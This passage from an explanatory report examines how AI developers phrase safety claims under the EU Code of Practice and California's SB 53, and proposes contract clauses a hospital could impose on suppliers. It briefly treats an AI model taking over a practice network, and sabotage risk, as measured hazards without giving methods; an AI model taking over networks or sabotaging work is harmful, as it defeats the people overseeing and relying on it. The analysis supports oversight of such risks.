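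The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further on measurement. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to define measurable tiers for each systemic risk. The tiers must refer to what the model can do and include at least one that the model has not reached. For Model M, the supplier might define the first tier as taking over a practice network in up to 1 per cent of attempts, the second as up to 10 per cent, and the third as anything higher. If M succeeds in 0.3 per cent of attempts, it is in the first tier, and a later result of 4 per cent would put it in the second.

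This means a test result could show the supplier's claim to be false, unlike a claim of "very low risk". But the supplier chooses the tiers, decides which are acceptable, and may use other criteria where tiers are unsuitable. Signing the code is also voluntary.

Published outside reviews have exposed vague wording more directly than these laws have. METR's reviews let readers compare successive versions of a claim, and the review of DeepMind's case listed the words that nobody could interpret. But the companies agreed to these reviews, and published criticism does not oblige them to rewrite anything.

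### Does SB 53 encourage exact claims or silence?

SB 53 also prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers must not mislead people about whether they follow their published frameworks. The prohibition does not apply to good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

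Developers may prefer to say less, because a specific claim such as "our filters block 99 per cent of dangerous requests" can be shown to be false, while "we have robust safeguards" is hard to attack. The law requires large developers to publish a framework and, when they release a new model, a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risk, but they can still write that summary in general terms.

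The exception for good faith should reassure a developer that makes an exact claim and keeps its evidence. If the supplier of Model M ran 299 attempts without a takeover and claimed a limit of 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, the claim would have been reasonable even if later tests gave 3 per cent. A supplier that ran no tests and wrote "very low" would have less evidence that its claim was reasonable. The Boeing case suggests that a vague claim can also mislead people, as when a developer calls a risk very low while its staff are urgently repairing a safeguard.

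So far, the wording has hardly changed. Anthropic's rating of sabotage risk in its report on Opus 4.6 differs by one word from its rating before the law took effect. Two reports from one company cannot show the law's effect, and other pressures also affect how Anthropic writes. The penalty is also small. Boeing paid 200 times the maximum for one violation of SB 53, and that maximum is less than 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue, which must exceed $500 million under the law's definition.

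The law probably improves claims about what a company has done more than claims about how likely a disaster is. Investigators can check records to see whether a company ran a test or kept a filter switched on, but an overall risk rating without a number rarely conflicts with any single record.

### What a regulator or buyer can require

A regulator can make its requirements licence conditions, and a buyer can put its own in a contract. The hospital has the most influence before it signs. The clauses below are examples for its contracts with the suppliers of the shuttle and of Model M.

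| What the hospital requires | A clause that it could use | Why it helps |
|---|---|---|
| A limit | "The shuttles cause, on average, no more than 2 injury events per million kilometres, counting every event that hurts someone." | "Acceptably safe" commits the supplier to nothing that the hospital can measure |
| Known problems | "With each claim, the supplier lists every safety fault that it is investigating or repairing." | Boeing gave its assurance while redesigning its software |
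| Unfinished work | "The page that states the top claim also states how many hazards remain open or unclassified." | The Nimrod's open hazards did not appear in the word "safe" |
| An outside check | "The hospital appoints the reviewer, who may publish the findings without the supplier's approval." | An adviser who shares the supplier's assumptions may miss the same hazards |
| A fixed meaning | "'Catastrophic risk' has the meaning in SB 53 on the date of this contract." | The supplier cannot change the definition after a bad result |
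| Notice of changes | "The supplier tells the hospital before it changes version 3 of M, and sends new test results." | The old results may not apply to a new version |

The hospital could also promise not to cite the agreed limit as evidence that the supplier disregards safety. This would reduce one risk of naming a number, but the promise would not bind an injured patient, who could still show the figure to a court.

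A payment attached to the limit would reward suppliers that can meet it. Suppose the contract makes the shuttle supplier pay £50,000 in any year with three or more injury events. If the shuttles cause 2 events per million kilometres, the supplier has about a 6 per cent chance of paying in a given year, so the clause costs it about £3,000 a year on average. The average is about £24,000 at 6 events per million kilometres and about £5 at 0.2, the designers' goal.

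A supplier that believes its safety case should therefore charge very little to accept the clause. If it asks for £20,000 a year, or offers to replace the number with "the highest standards of safety", the hospital should ask what the supplier knows about its shuttles. The supplier may only be cautious about an unfamiliar kind of contract, so its answer matters more than the price, and the hospital should get it in writing too.
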